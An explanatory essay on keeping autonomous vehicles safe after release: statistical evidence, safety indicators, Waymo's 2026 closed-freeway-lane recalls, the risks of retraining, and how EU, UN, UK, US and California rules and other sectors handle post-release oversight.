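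Statisticians have proposed ways to apply some evidence from an old software version to a new one. Salako and Muhammad describe work that lets a developer use the old version's record if the developer can justify, with a stated confidence, that the new version is no worse. Another approach is to look for a trend across versions. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's road tests, while the company kept updating its software. They tracked how often test drivers took over and found that the models, once corrected for past errors, could help in planning further tests. A falling takeover rate does not necessarily mean a falling crash rate, because test drivers also take over when nothing dangerous is happening.

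Zhao and colleagues also use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which reduces the distance needed by counting evidence from before release. The developer states only the confidence it can justify, and the method then assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with that statement. Suppose the robotaxi team can justify 90% confidence that its cars enter closed lanes no more than once per 100 million miles. In the least favourable case, the true rate is exactly that, or, with the remaining 10% probability, just over the claimed limit of one per 10 million. Each clean mile makes the second possibility less likely. The distance needed for 95% confidence in the claim is then:

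| Justified confidence before release | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 50% | 33 million |

Good evidence from before release can therefore replace most of the 30 million miles, but evidence that supports only 50% confidence replaces none of them. The method is conservative about everything except this starting confidence, so a team that starts at 90% when its evidence supports 50% will stop collecting data far too early.

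### Who sets the thresholds

The developer normally chooses the claims, measurements and thresholds. A company could set its limit at ten entries into coned-off areas instead of three, or decide after a bad month that a wheel across the cones does not count as an entry. A safety case usually has too many claims for each to have an indicator, so the company could also leave the awkward ones unmeasured.

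Fixing the definitions before release prevents some of this. Denney and Pai insist that the indicator keep counting failures against the original requirement even after an operator relaxes a safety measure. Otherwise, those failures would disappear from the record. An outside assessor could keep the original definitions and decide whether to approve changes to them, but this works only if the assessor also sees the raw data.

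Ratiu and colleagues also suggest measuring whether the indicators themselves are working, using what they call meta-SPIs. One counts accidents that no lower-level indicator gave warning of. Another shows when new breaches occur before the team has finished analysing the last ones, and a third shows when breaches continue after the supposed remedy. The first would show that a company had set its early thresholds too high, but only after an accident. They present these checks as a starting point and have not yet tested them on a fleet.

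### Releasing a system while confidence is still growing

Wagner and Carlan accept that confidence will be low when a vehicle enters service. All its SPIs should be within their thresholds by then, but there will be too little data to be sure they will stay there. Their framework allows release based on a combination of testing, careful engineering, a good safety culture and feedback from the road. They explicitly reject the argument that standards can be low at first because later updates will fix the faults.

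The practical argument for releasing a system before its safety has been proven is that developers might otherwise never release one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that proof from failure-free operation alone can take an infeasible amount of testing. If the new vehicles really are safer than human drivers, delay also leaves people exposed to more risk on the road. Developers can limit the harm from a mistake by starting with a small fleet.

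Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a formal version of this last idea by Bishop and colleagues. At each stage, the developer calculates a cautious lower bound on the chance of operating without a failure for a limited further period, and uses it to decide how large the next stage should be. In the closed-lane example, which starts with 90% confidence, the chance of driving the first 5 million miles after release without an entry is at least 86%. After 5 million miles without an entry, the chance for the next 5 million is at least 93%.

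The main objection is that pedestrians and road workers bear part of the risk while the company collects its data, and nobody has asked for their consent. Under the stricter approach in ISO 21448, developers should have reduced the risk to a reasonable level before release. Waymo's crash record, however good, came from cars already carrying passengers, so it can't show that the decision to release them was justified at the time.

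Developers may also learn less from a small pilot than they hope. A vehicle ten times as dangerous as the average American driver in 2013 would cause, on average, about 0.1 deaths in its first million miles, so there is a 90% chance that nobody would die. But it would also cause nearly eight reported injuries, compared with fewer than one for human drivers, so the team would almost certainly notice the problem. If the vehicle were only twice as dangerous as the average driver, it would cause about 1.5 injuries, which the team could easily mistake for bad luck.

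A pilot deployment can protect the public from a very bad system, but the decision to expand it still depends largely on early indicators and evidence from before release. Gradual release seems defensible if the evidence from before release already supports an acceptable level of risk for people near the first vehicles, and if the developer has committed to limits on the fleet's growth. The developer should also name in advance who can order the cars off the road, because by the third closed-lane entry it may have thousands of paying customers and a strong reason to dispute whether the lane was marked as closed.

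## How faults found in service are corrected

When an indicator shows that a claim in the safety case is false, the operator first keeps vehicles out of situations where the hazard arises, usually within hours. Engineers then look for the cause and choose a remedy. They identify which parts of the safety case the remedy affects and repeat the tests that support those parts. The operator releases the new version to a few vehicles and then to the rest, while the safety team watches for the fault to return.

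A fault may be remedied without new software. Suppose the campus shuttle has twice braked late for a delivery cart coming out of a gate behind the library. The university could close that stretch to the shuttle the same afternoon. It could mark the gate on the shuttle's map the next day so that the shuttle slows down there, or ask the delivery firm to use another gate from the following week. Retraining the detector to recognise carts might take two months. If nothing worked, the university could withdraw the shuttle. The quick remedies make a collision at that gate less likely, but the shuttle still recognises carts no better than before and could brake late for one elsewhere on the loop.

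Waymo went through this process twice in 2026, after its robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes.

### Thirteen entries in just over five weeks

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025, after years of testing on California's highways, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April, according to Waymo's filing to the US regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's Field Safety Committee started meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

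On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes another way, by driving between the cones. In its filing, Waymo blames software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until engineers had found the causes.

The April measures seem to have dealt mainly with how the first six cars entered. Better notice of a planned closure helps a car choose another ramp, but helps less if the car later steers between cones to get away from something else.

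All 13 entries fell on three dates. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so an operator can prevent some entries by reacting quickly to the first. If a robotaxi reaches a closure every 15 minutes and the operator takes an hour to notice the first entry and warn the fleet, up to four more cars will reach it before the warning.

### Tracing what the June remedy affected

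Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The company began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June. Waymo described the fault as "an area of improvement" (Quartz, 2026).

Before such a release, engineers need a change-impact analysis, which traces the change through the safety case to every claim, assumption and test result that depended on the old version. In a diagram like the shuttle's, they start at the changed part, follow the arrows up to the claims it supports, and check the context and assumptions beside each claim. They then decide which old test results still apply.

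Waymo has not published its analysis. The changes in the left-hand column come from its filing, and the other two columns give examples of what such an analysis would need to cover:

| Change in June | Claim it could weaken | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of construction zones | The car does not brake without reason. | Drive past a lorry carrying cones. |
| More priority for construction zones over other hazards | The car avoids debris and stopped vehicles. | Put a stopped vehicle beside a closed lane. |
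| Lower speed where the car may be in a construction zone | Drivers behind have time to react. | Simulate slowing in dense traffic. |
| More help from remote staff | Staff answer in time. | Have ten cars ask for help at once. |

The new priorities are probably the hardest change to test. A car should normally stay out of a closed lane, but crossing the cones could be right if the lane is empty and the car would otherwise hit someone. If the tests include only closures without such an emergency, a car that never crosses the cones would score well. The lower speed also matters because it could lead to more rear-end collisions, which already make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

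This kind of tracing finds only the connections that the safety case contains. Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the Nimrod found that design flaws introduced at three stages, between about 1969 and 1989, had contributed to the fire. The last stage was the permanent addition of air-to-air refuelling. An engineer who examined only the refuelling equipment could miss the danger from a hot pipe installed years earlier. Engineers therefore also need to repeat some tests of the whole system, including tests whose results the change should not affect.

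### Why retraining can break what worked

Changing one behaviour of a machine-learning model without affecting others is especially hard. The model's behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which training adjusts to reduce errors across many examples, and each weight may help the model recognise many different things.

A toy detector can show the problem. It gives every object a score for orange colour and a score for stripes, each between 0 and 1, and calculates

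0.6 × orange + 0.8 × stripes.

For example, a detector might multiply two scores by weights of 0.6 and 0.8, add the results, and report a construction barrier if the total is at least 1. A striped cone with scores of 1 and 1 gets 1.4. A new type of barrel with scores of 1 and 0.25 gets only 0.8, so the detector misses it. Retraining corrects this by raising the first weight to 0.9, which gives the barrel 1.1. But the total for an orange lorry with scores of 1 and 0.15 also rises, from 0.72 to 1.02, so the car now brakes for lorries it used to follow normally.

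A real network may have millions of weights, so engineers can't check the effects of each change by hand. In the extreme case, called "catastrophic forgetting", a network trained on new examples loses much of its ability on the old ones.

A new model can score higher overall and still fail on scenes the old one handled. Suppose the old model handles 9,800 of 10,000 recorded scenes and the new one handles 9,850. The new model may have fixed 120 failures and introduced 70. Engineers should therefore compare the two versions scene by scene and examine the new failures.

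The tests also need enough scenes. If retraining has broken the response to one familiar scene in 1,000, then by the rule of three, the tests need about 3,000 randomly chosen familiar scenes for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A fleet that met a million familiar scenes a day would encounter the fault about 1,000 times in that day.

Mixing old examples into the new training data reduces forgetting. Keeping part of the network fixed also helps, but it limits what the model can learn. Engineers can run the new version in "shadow mode" on vehicles in service, where it makes decisions without controlling the car, and study each disagreement with the version in control. Shadow mode cannot show what would have happened if the new version had been driving, because other drivers respond to what the car actually did.

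Rewriting ordinary rules can also cause new faults. Waymo says the software affected by its school-bus recall was first released on 20 August 2025, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. Features meant to keep its cars out of the way of fire engines had apparently undermined the claim that the cars stop for school buses.

Waymo's school-bus update may not have corrected the fault. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering nearly 3,000 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

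### The freeway entries return

Published accounts of the freeway fault list no further incidents for 14 weeks after Waymo's return on 25 June. Rivers, citing the later recall documents, reports that Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall documents quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

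The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo came up behind a police traffic break, in which officers turn on their lights and weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, for example while a crew removes debris. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that drivers who have never seen a traffic break tend to slow down and stay behind the police. The Waymo tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

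California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The spokesperson added that the new incidents came after restrictions and corrections made in response to the incidents of 18 May. The department will keep the restriction in place until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

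By 17 November, Waymo had stopped freeway driving nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The state's order did not require a pause outside California, but the wider pause made sense because cars elsewhere could have the same fault.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. Waymo had already finished the update for hand-directed junctions on 6 November. The closed-lane recall still had no permanent remedy at the end of November, so Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways.

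The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles with fifth-generation driving systems that could use freeways without a driver. Each November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's entire driverless fleet, including those with sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report that gave 3,871 for the November recalls, a figure that probably came from the June filing.

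### What is known about the failed correction

The June filing named two problems, wrong priorities and poor recognition. Waymo changed the software to address both, but cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn. Wilkins reports that these incidents involved both generations of the system. The update of 6 November was meant to reduce how often cars encountered closed lanes, but it did not prevent the three entries on 9 November.

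The public record does not show why the June correction was not enough. Its tests may have left out some cone layouts, or a later release may have undone part of the improvement. The company's information about planned roadworks may have been incomplete, or the fleet may have passed more closures in October than in July. Each explanation needs a different remedy. For example, new software will not help much if the main problem is that a road authority reports closures late.

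Waymo describes the recalls as standard steps in its safety process and says that the entries into closed freeway lanes caused no collisions or injuries. It also cites its crash record, but the comparison it uses leaves out freeways.

None of the 11 entries led to a collision, which is encouraging, but 11 is too few to show that such entries are safe. Even if the entries were independent, the true collision rate could still be almost one in four, at 95% confidence. Workers in a closed lane are also likely to be on foot, with little protection. California's restriction therefore seems justified, particularly because Waymo's own update had failed within three days.

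### How long it takes to confirm a fix

Waymo can release its next correction to a few cars first. This would limit the harm if the correction failed, but it would also take longer to confirm whether the correction worked.

The 11 entries from 1 October to 9 November averaged one every 3.6 days. If a tenth of the fleet drove the same freeways with unrepaired software, it would average one entry about every 36 days and have a 44% chance of going a whole month without one. A month without an entry would therefore be weak evidence that the fix worked. Showing with 95% confidence that the new rate was lower than the old one would take about 109 days without an entry, and possibly longer, because several cars may enter the same closure and those entries are not independent.

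Waymo went 14 weeks without a listed entry after the June update. To judge whether the update had worked, an assessor would need to know how many closures the cars had passed in that time.

Tests can produce this evidence faster than waiting for it to accumulate in service. A team can recreate each known case of a car entering a closed lane on a test track, then vary the spacing of the cones, the lighting and the nearby traffic. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes, the team needs about 3,000 varied closures without an entry. Simulation could supply most of these if the team can show that the simulated cones produce realistic sensor data.

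Paoletto reports that Waymo will continue testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car. The specialist can stop the car from entering a closed area, so the team should record each takeover near a closure as a possible failure. Otherwise, the specialist's takeovers could make the software look better than it is.

Once the cars return to service without a specialist, the company needs a threshold for stopping them again. If a fault has already come back once, a single new entry is a reasonable threshold.

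### Wear, repairs and maps

Some faults develop without any change to the software. When the shuttle was new, it could detect people at 20 m, and it needs to detect them at 12.5 m or more to stop with 2 m to spare. If fine scratches on the sensor cover reduce the range by 0.25 m a month, the shuttle will reach that limit after 30 months. If the loss could be twice as fast, the team has to replace the cover within 15 months or measure the range regularly. The mapped lamp post that the shuttle used to detect mud on its sensor could also reveal this slower decline.

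A repair can also introduce an error. If a mechanic refits a camera pointing one degree off, an object 100 m away appears about 1.75 m to one side, which is nearly half the width of a freeway lane. The car might then place a row of cones in the wrong lane even though its detector recognised every cone. The safety case therefore needs evidence that mechanics recalibrate the sensors after such a repair, and that a car cannot return to service until it passes a calibration check.

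Replacement parts need a change-impact analysis too. A new camera may have the same resolution as the old one but show orange slightly differently in the dark. The team should test the detector with the new camera before fitting it to the whole fleet, and record which camera each vehicle has. Without that record, engineers who find a fault cannot tell whether the software or the camera caused it.

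How long a map stays wrong after a road changes depends on how often the fleet uses that road. On a main road that a robotaxi passes every ten minutes, the fleet can discover a change almost at once. On a side street that a robotaxi uses every five days, the map may be wrong for most of a week. A map of roadworks also depends on notices from road authorities and on contractors keeping to their schedules. The safety case can use a map to reduce the number of surprises, but the first car to reach a change will have the old map. That car must still drive safely and recognise a closed lane that the map doesn't show.

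### Widening the limits safely

Waymo's return to California's freeways will enlarge the operational design domain (ODD) of its cars there, just as the first freeway service did. The developer needs a separate argument for the added conditions that identifies the hazards they bring and gives evidence that the cars can handle them.

A difference in speed alone makes much of that evidence less applicable. A car that takes three seconds to recognise a row of cones travels about 34 m before recognising them at 25 mph, and 87 m at 65 mph. Its energy in a collision is nearly seven times as great at the higher speed. Success near city roadworks therefore gives only limited support to a claim about freeways.

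Before expanding its service, Waymo tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads. These steps did not prevent the freeway entries, perhaps because a test fleet passes far fewer closures than a commercial one. It would be sensible to widen the limits first where closures are rare, for example on one stretch of freeway when no work is planned, and to add night driving later.

Regulators may have to approve each step. California DMV regulations set out a specific application for amending the operating conditions in a company's permit. A larger service area may also need new procedures for passengers. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission approved an updated passenger safety plan for Waymo's larger service area and its new Ojai vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

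The developer should set the conditions for each step in advance, such as the system passing 3,000 closures without entering one, and be ready to restore the narrower limits. It also has to repeat the tests from the original domain.

### End of support and retirement

Someone has to make all these corrections. Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer stops supplying software after eight years. The shuttle may run as well as it did the day before, but the university can no longer repair a security flaw or retrain the detector to recognise a new kind of scooter. It could narrow the ODD, for example by closing the loop to scooters. It could also pay another company to maintain the software, but only if that company can get the source code, the training data and the safety case.

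A manufacturer can also shut down suddenly. Cruise went out of business less than two years after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. An operator that depends on another company's software should therefore agree in advance who will take over support, and should stop the service if nobody does.

The team should decide early which events will end the shuttle's service. Reasonable triggers include the end of security updates, a shortage of replacement sensors, and a fault that the team cannot correct within a set time. As the end of service approaches, the operator is strongly tempted to postpone spending on inspections and repairs, although old parts may need more of both.

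Retiring the shuttle also involves hazards, such as damaged batteries and stored video of passengers. The records of faults and corrections are worth keeping because the next shuttle will face many of the same problems. If the university sells the vehicle, it should first disable the driverless mode, because otherwise the buyer could run the shuttle on another site, where its safety case does not apply.

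## What regulators require over the life of a system

Whether a university may run the campus shuttle, and whether anyone can stop a later owner from running it on the wrong site, depends on the law. Rules for autonomous vehicles differ mainly in whether the developer needs a safety case, who sets the operational limits, whether the vehicle must enforce them, and what the developer must report or correct after release. In December 2026 the position for road vehicles was roughly this:

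| Rules | Status | Safety case | Who sets the limits | Must the vehicle enforce them? | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026, but not yet binding by themselves | Yes | Manufacturer | Yes | Monitoring, incident reports and audits |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Yes, under the name "safety concept" | Manufacturer | Yes | Monitoring, incident reports and audits |
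| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, but detailed rules unfinished | Expected in the detailed rules | Government, in each authorisation | Expected in the detailed rules | Fines, or loss of the authorisation |
| US federal law | In force | No, though a bill would require one | Manufacturer | No general rule | Crash reports and recalls |
| California's permit rules | In force, with some parts phased in | Yes | Manufacturer, subject to the permit | Yes | Reports, and limits on the permit or its suspension |

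### Rules that are adopted but not yet in force

The UN rules exist in two versions because countries admit cars to the market in two ways. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a model that each country has to write into its own law. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve a type of vehicle before sale and accept one another's approvals. The UN's vehicle forum adopted both on 24 June 2026. Their technical requirements are the same, as the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS*.

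The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July. The regulation will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

Under both versions, a system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The manufacturer shows this with a safety case. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, which is a set of documented processes for finding and controlling risks. Auditors must check these processes over the system's whole lifecycle, UN News (2026) reports. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft set no numerical performance thresholds. For example, one requirement is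 that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

Authorities will therefore need help deciding what counts as enough evidence. A draft guidance document on GlobalAutoRegs (2026) covers the structure of a safety case, among other topics, but the drafters were still revising it in September. In October the European Commission proposed several amendments, including an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. Such a plan might have helped during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. The final drafts of the amendments are due by January 2029.

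Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles to drive themselves in stated locations and circumstances, and license companies that run vehicles without anyone responsible on board. The Act also provides for government safety principles, under which authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In *UN automated driving regulation*, the lawyer Gardner (2026) wrote in July that the secondary legislation on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring was still to come. He expects Britain to use the UN rules for much of the technical assessment.

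### How EU law treats the boundary

The EU has had binding rules since September 2022. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a national authority must approve the driving system before the manufacturer can sell the vehicle. The rules cover fully automated vehicles in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated parking.

The manufacturer sets the operational design domain (ODD). The vehicle must recognise the ODD's boundaries, including conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and type of road, and must anticipate leaving the ODD. When it reaches a boundary, it must stop in a minimal risk condition and warn any operator. The authority checks some of this itself, with tests that include reaching the boundary, losing the data link and having no remote operator present.

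These rules would have required most of what the shuttle's first safety case lacked. They also limit the vehicle's combined horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s² in normal driving if passengers may be standing, so the shuttle's braking limit of 2 m/s² would comply on a straight road.

The regulation compares the vehicle's risk with that of a manually driven one, both overall and in each scenario that matters for safety. A vehicle that halved total deaths but was worse than human drivers at pedestrian crossings should fail. This requirement is close to Koopman and Widen's constraint against shifting risk onto pedestrians, though the regulation's comparison covers only driving inside the ODD.

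Two details of the regulation look weak in light of the accidents. The first is that after a collision, the vehicle must aim to stop and then to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise's robotaxi did stop, then dragged the pedestrian while trying to pull over. The regulation requires the vehicle to come to rest in "the safest possible place", but the car's software has to judge where that is. The second is that the vehicle may resume normal operation after self-checks, without any person confirming that nobody is underneath.

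The other weakness is that the required data include no separate entry for leaving the ODD, although drafters of the UN rules recommended one. The vehicle must record collisions, failures and every manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition, along with the software version. An exit that the vehicle detects will therefore be recorded as a stop, and one that it misses may not be recorded at all.

The EU also lets most driverless vehicles use its exemptions only if the manufacturer registers no more than 1,500 of a type there each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted this limit from 24 March 2026 for automated parking at up to 30 km/h. It also addresses a common false alarm, in which a brief positioning error makes a parking car appear to have left its ODD. The car can continue once it has confirmed where it is.

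Member states keep the right to regulate traffic and local transport services, so approval of a vehicle does not settle where it may run. The engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA (2023) therefore proposes two approvals, one for the vehicle and one for its deployment in a particular environment. Under this proposal, even if the shuttle were already approved for sale, someone would still have to consider the contractors' vans on this campus.

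### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves the vehicles before sale. The standards cover things such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how well a computer drives. By law they must be objective, with a test that a vehicle either passes or fails. Safety cases are hard to fit into these standards partly because there is no agreed threshold for accepting an argument.

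The federal regulator, NHTSA, relies on oversight after deployment. If a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer must recall it, even if it met every standard. The manufacturer must report the defect within five working days of deciding that it exists. Most recalls start with the manufacturer's own decision, though NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. NHTSA does not approve the remedy in advance.

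NHTSA also collects reports of crashes involving automated driving. In 2026 it asked for approval to keep collecting them for three more years, with fewer requirements and more focus on safety-critical information. Crash reports generally leave out near misses and obstruction.

No federal safety-case requirement is in force, but the SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced on 5 February 2026, would create one. Sidley, in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, calls the requirement central to the bill. A subcommittee voted 12 to 11 on 10 February to send the bill to the full committee, which is the last action that Congress Docket (2026) lists.

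Smart Cities Dive reported that an earlier draft of the bill would have let manufacturers certify their own safety cases and file them with NHTSA. States could not have regulated vehicles with a safety case on file, although they might have kept some powers over vehicles already in use. In testimony for the Center for Auto Safety, Brooks (2026) objected to the bill's "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority". The objection is persuasive if the filed document replaces a state's permit. California could then lose a power it has used against real hazards, and no official would have to accept the manufacturer's safety case.

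NHTSA has also asked for public comment on the draft UN rules (2026), but Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy them into its regulations. The rules could still influence what American officials and courts expect of a careful developer.

### California's permits

California fills part of the federal gap by deciding who may operate on its roads. Its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Developers must test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to deploy. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. The developer must also provide "a structured safety case" covering hardware, software and operations.

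Finishing a 50,000-mile phase without a reported injury would, on its own, be very weak evidence that a vehicle is safe. At the American injury rate of 2013, human drivers would cause about 0.04 reported injuries over that distance. A vehicle ten times as dangerous would cause about 0.4, so it would have a 68% chance of finishing the phase without one.

California's deployment rules have required developers since 2018 to disclose the ODD and certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside it. The newer rules also let people outside the company impose a limit. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes emergency geofencing messages, which public officials can use to order vehicles to leave an area. During a fire, for example, the fire service could close several streets to robotaxis without waiting for each car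 to detect the smoke. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department trimmed its first version of this rule after commenters said it went beyond state law. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

The rules also set training and qualification standards for remote staff. People who drive a vehicle remotely need a special permit. Those who only advise it need an ordinary driving licence, although the department first proposed a permit for them too.

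The law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that robotaxi companies must still meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says public entities and universities can now operate driverless transit vehicles of up to 14,001 pounds, which could include a campus shuttle if it runs on public roads.

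### Approval and recall when nobody foresaw the hazard

Where regulators require approval before sale, a manufacturer must convince someone else that the vehicle is safe before exposing the public to it. An assessor may notice that the tests left out wheelchair users, or that the safety argument never connects the alarm to the brakes. But an authority knows no more than the manufacturer about hazards that do not yet exist at the time of approval, such as the campus scooters.

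Europe's annual limit may reduce the harm from unforeseen hazards more than its tests do. If a manufacturer put 1,500 vehicles on the road and each drove 50,000 miles in a year, they would cover 75 million miles. A hazard that caused one accident per 10 million miles would then cause seven or eight accidents. In a fleet of 15,000, it would cause 75. But the limit applies to new registrations, so the fleet can grow each year, and the limit does not depend on how good the safety evidence is.

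Recall law has a different advantage, which is that it covers hazards the regulator did not predict or write a rule about. NHTSA had no standard on flooded roads or closed freeway lanes, but Waymo still had to treat its cars' behaviour there as a defect. American companies can also correct software quickly. Waymo began installing its first freeway remedy eight days after deciding on the recall.

A slow approval process could make things worse at that point. If an authority took six weeks to assess the same update, an unrestricted fleet would drive into closed lanes about 12 more times in the meantime, at the autumn rate of one incident every 3.6 days. Authorities should let an operator narrow its limits at once and reserve the slower review for changes in how the vehicle drives. The review has some value, since Waymo's quick remedy did not last.

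The weakness of the recall system is that a hazard usually has to appear on the road before a recall, and the company responsible normally decides when the hazard counts as a defect. A recall does not by itself take vehicles off the road. Waymo's cars kept driving under interim restrictions while the company worked on a permanent remedy for floods. Regulators can act faster through their permit powers. California imposed its freeway restriction in November 2026, eight days before Waymo's recall, and had also acted before Cruise's recall.

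Europe continues to regulate manufacturers after approving a vehicle. The manufacturer must report safety-relevant incidents to the authorities and the Commission. Its certificate for the safety management system lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier if the company does not immediately correct a major failing. The vehicle may then lose its approval as well. An authority willing to use these powers has more leverage before an accident than NHTSA does.

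I would not infer from the two regions' accident records which approach is safer. Waymo alone has driven hundreds of millions of driverless miles in the United States, and Europe has nothing comparable. The companies, roads and traffic also differ. California's legal powers seem the most useful for unforeseen hazards, because the state can demand evidence before deployment and restrict the service within days if that evidence proves wrong.

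### Aircraft, ships and medical devices

Other sectors also bound safe use, but they more often leave a person to act at the boundary.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the term ODD for the machine-learning component of an aircraft system and "operational domain" for the system around it. For a camera that finds the runway, the system's operational domain might include the permitted approach angles, while the component's ODD would also describe the brightness and contrast of the images. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance, the agency asks developers to monitor whether the inputs stay inside the ODD and to tell the user when they do not. The paper covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one, so a pilot or air traffic controller would take over when inputs leave the ODD, and the safety case has to show that they would have time to do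 so.

The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships uses an "operational envelope", which covers the conditions in which the ship can operate and how people and software divide the work. Too few staff in the control centre could therefore put a ship outside its envelope even in perfect weather. An ODD for a robotaxi fleet that lists only roads and weather would not cover a similar staff shortage. If the ship cannot stay within the envelope, it enters a planned fallback state, such as holding its position or anchoring. A human master remains responsible throughout but may be ashore. The organisation is introducing the code as a voluntary one first and plans for a mandatory version to take effect in 2032.

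Medical device regulators ask manufacturers to state a device's "intended use", meaning what it is for and who should use it. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. It was intended for people aged 22 or over who had diabetes but had not been diagnosed with retinopathy. The FDA advised against using it on pregnant patients because retinopathy can progress quickly during pregnancy.

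The software can reject a blurred photograph, but it cannot detect from one that a patient is pregnant, so clinic staff have to ask. If they do not, the device may work exactly as designed on a patient outside its intended use, much as Autopilot did on roads with cross traffic. American doctors may also choose to use a device outside its stated purpose, so the intended use limits what the manufacturer can claim more firmly than it limits what doctors do.

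After release, US medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their product may have contributed to, generally within 30 days. A significant change normally needs a new review. But the FDA can authorise a plan for future changes that includes the tests each change must pass, and the maker can then carry out those changes without applying again. This approach would suit vehicle software too. An authority could agree beforehand on the tests for a better cone detector, but still review an extension of the ODD to freeways.

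### Whether a regulator can check the argument

A legal requirement for a safety case achieves little unless the official who receives it can assess its content. Under the EU rules, the authority makes "spot checks" to establish that the argument is understandable and logical and that the vehicle implements it. It also checks that the manufacturer has robust validation plans and has completed them.

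Suppose a safety case has 1,000 claims and the evidence for 20 of them is inadequate. An assessor who checks 50 at random has a 64% chance of picking at least one of the 20. If only five are inadequate, the chance falls to 23%. An experienced assessor would choose better than at random, starting with braking, remote assistance and any topics the company seems reluctant to discuss. But no sample of the claims will include a hazard that is missing from the safety case.

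Assessors need the data behind a safety case, because they cannot tell from a summary of a simulation whether the developer removed unfavorable runs. EU authorities can inspect the manufacturer's safety analyses at approval and afterwards, and can witness tests or require more of them. Reproducing a result is harder when it depends on a company's simulator and millions of recorded scenes. The UN rules partly address this by requiring manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible and where they stop being reliable.

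The EU requires assessors to be competent, but few people have the necessary expertise. Its authorities have also needed more and more explanation of the regulation. The European Commission (2025) published a second addendum to its 2024 interpretation, with guidance on the authorities' own tests and on the ODD. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) warn that regulators, engineers and lawyers cannot communicate without common notions of "safety" and "risk".

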